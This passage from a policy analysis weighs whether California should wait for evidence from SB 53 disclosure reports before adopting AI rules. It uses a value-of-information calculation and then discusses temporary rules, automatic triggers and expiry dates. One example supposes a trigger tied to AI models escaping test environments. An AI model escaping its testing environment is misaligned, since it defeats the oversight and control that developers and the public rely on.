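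Suppose two years of reports would give them a signal that identifies the right rule 80% of the time. If they wait and follow it, they will choose the wrong rule 20% of the time, so their expected loss from the choice falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The information is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

The public has neither rule during those two years. If this causes harm of *h* a year, waiting is worthwhile only if 2*h* is less than 3, so *h* must be below 1.5. If the signal is 60% accurate, the expected loss falls only to 4, so the information is worth 1 and *h* must be below 0.5.

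In general, if the wrong rule costs C, the signal is right with probability p (at least one half) and the wait lasts T years, waiting pays when

h < C × (p − 0.5) / T.

The table gives the limit on yearly harm when C is 10.

| Accuracy of the signal | Two-year wait | One-year wait | Eight-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

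Waiting eight months for a signal that is 60% accurate justifies tolerating as much harm per year as waiting two years for one that is 80% accurate. A state can therefore get more from its disclosure law by acting on the reports sooner, as well as by improving them.

The calculation favors waiting in several ways. It assumes harm stays the same each year, but more capable models could raise it. If harm doubles in the second year, the total is three times the first year's harm, and with an 80% accurate signal, the first year's harm has to stay below 1 for waiting to be the better choice.

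It also assumes that legislators have no idea which rule is right. If they are already 80% confident in one rule, an 80% accurate signal doesn't help them, because even a signal favoring the other rule would leave them at 50-50, with no reason to switch. A 90% accurate signal would help, but it would cut their expected loss only from 2 to 1. Waiting makes sense for people who are truly unsure which rule is right, but many participants in the AI debate aren't that unsure.

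If newspapers and researchers would have given legislators a 70% accurate signal anyway, SB 53's filings add only ten percentage points of accuracy, which reduces the filings' value from 3 to 1.

Nobody knows the values of *h* or C for frontier AI. But someone who says California should wait for better evidence is assuming that *h* is small, that the signal will be good, or that the wrong rule would be very harmful. An opponent can ask which of these the person believes and why.

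### Acting and learning at the same time

A state can act while it learns by adopting a modest rule now and replacing it when the evidence arrives, an option the calculation has so far left out. Suppose a temporary testing requirement would prevent half of the yearly harm and cost 0.2 a year. After two years, legislators would use the same 80% accurate signal to choose a permanent rule, with an expected loss of 2.

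If *h* is 1, acting permanently today costs 5, waiting with no rule costs 4, and the temporary rule costs 3.4 (two years at 0.7 each, plus 2 from the final choice). In this example, the temporary rule is the best option whenever *h* is between 0.4 and 2.6. If *h* is below 0.4, the state should wait with no rule. If *h* is above 2.6, the harm is great enough that the state should adopt a permanent rule at once.

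A temporary rule can also improve the evidence, because officials could compare the results if every large developer had to run the same tests.

One objection to temporary rules is that they tend to become permanent, because companies build departments around them, agencies get used to them, and legislators move on to other subjects. The example also leaves out the cost of switching. If companies had to spend heavily on complying with the first rule and then again on its replacement, the temporary rule would look worse.

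Waiting can also become permanent. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the origins of three similar-sounding calls for more evidence. One comes from testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047. The similarity shows how easily people can ask for more research without saying how much would be enough. It doesn't show that the evidence about AI is as strong as the evidence about tobacco was.

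An automatic trigger forces legislators to decide in advance what evidence would justify a new requirement. For example, a law could make outside tests compulsory six months after developers report a second case of an AI model escaping a test environment. Legislators would settle the argument while they were calm, and the state would not need a new bill after each incident.

The weakness of this trigger is that companies decide which incidents count. If a second report will bring in compulsory tests, a developer has a strong reason to decide that an incident doesn't qualify. Triggers work better when they depend on facts that others can observe, such as a break-in that the victim reports. The simplest trigger is a date, which Illinois used when it delayed its audits until 2028 to give companies and auditors time to prepare.

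The Legislature could also change the law so that its inaction no longer blocks the Department of Technology's recommended definitions. The department could adopt them as regulations, which would take effect after six months unless the Legislature passed a bill to stop them. Definitions recommended in January would then apply from July, six months earlier than under the normal timetable. This would restore much of the power that SB 53 lost in 2025, but with a clearer check on it.

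An expiry date gives legislators a reason to read the reports. If California passed a testing rule that expired on 1 January 2030, the Legislature would have three yearly digests by the time it had to decide whether to renew the rule. Legislators would also have the evidence while making a decision, which is when earlier programs had the most influence.

But expiry dates help opponents of a rule, who then only have to block its renewal. After three years without a catastrophe, legislators might let a useful rule lapse just because it seemed unnecessary. They could avoid this by having a stricter rule take effect if they failed to renew the first one. Companies that wanted a milder rule would then have to show that it was safe enough, and much of the evidence for that is in their own files.
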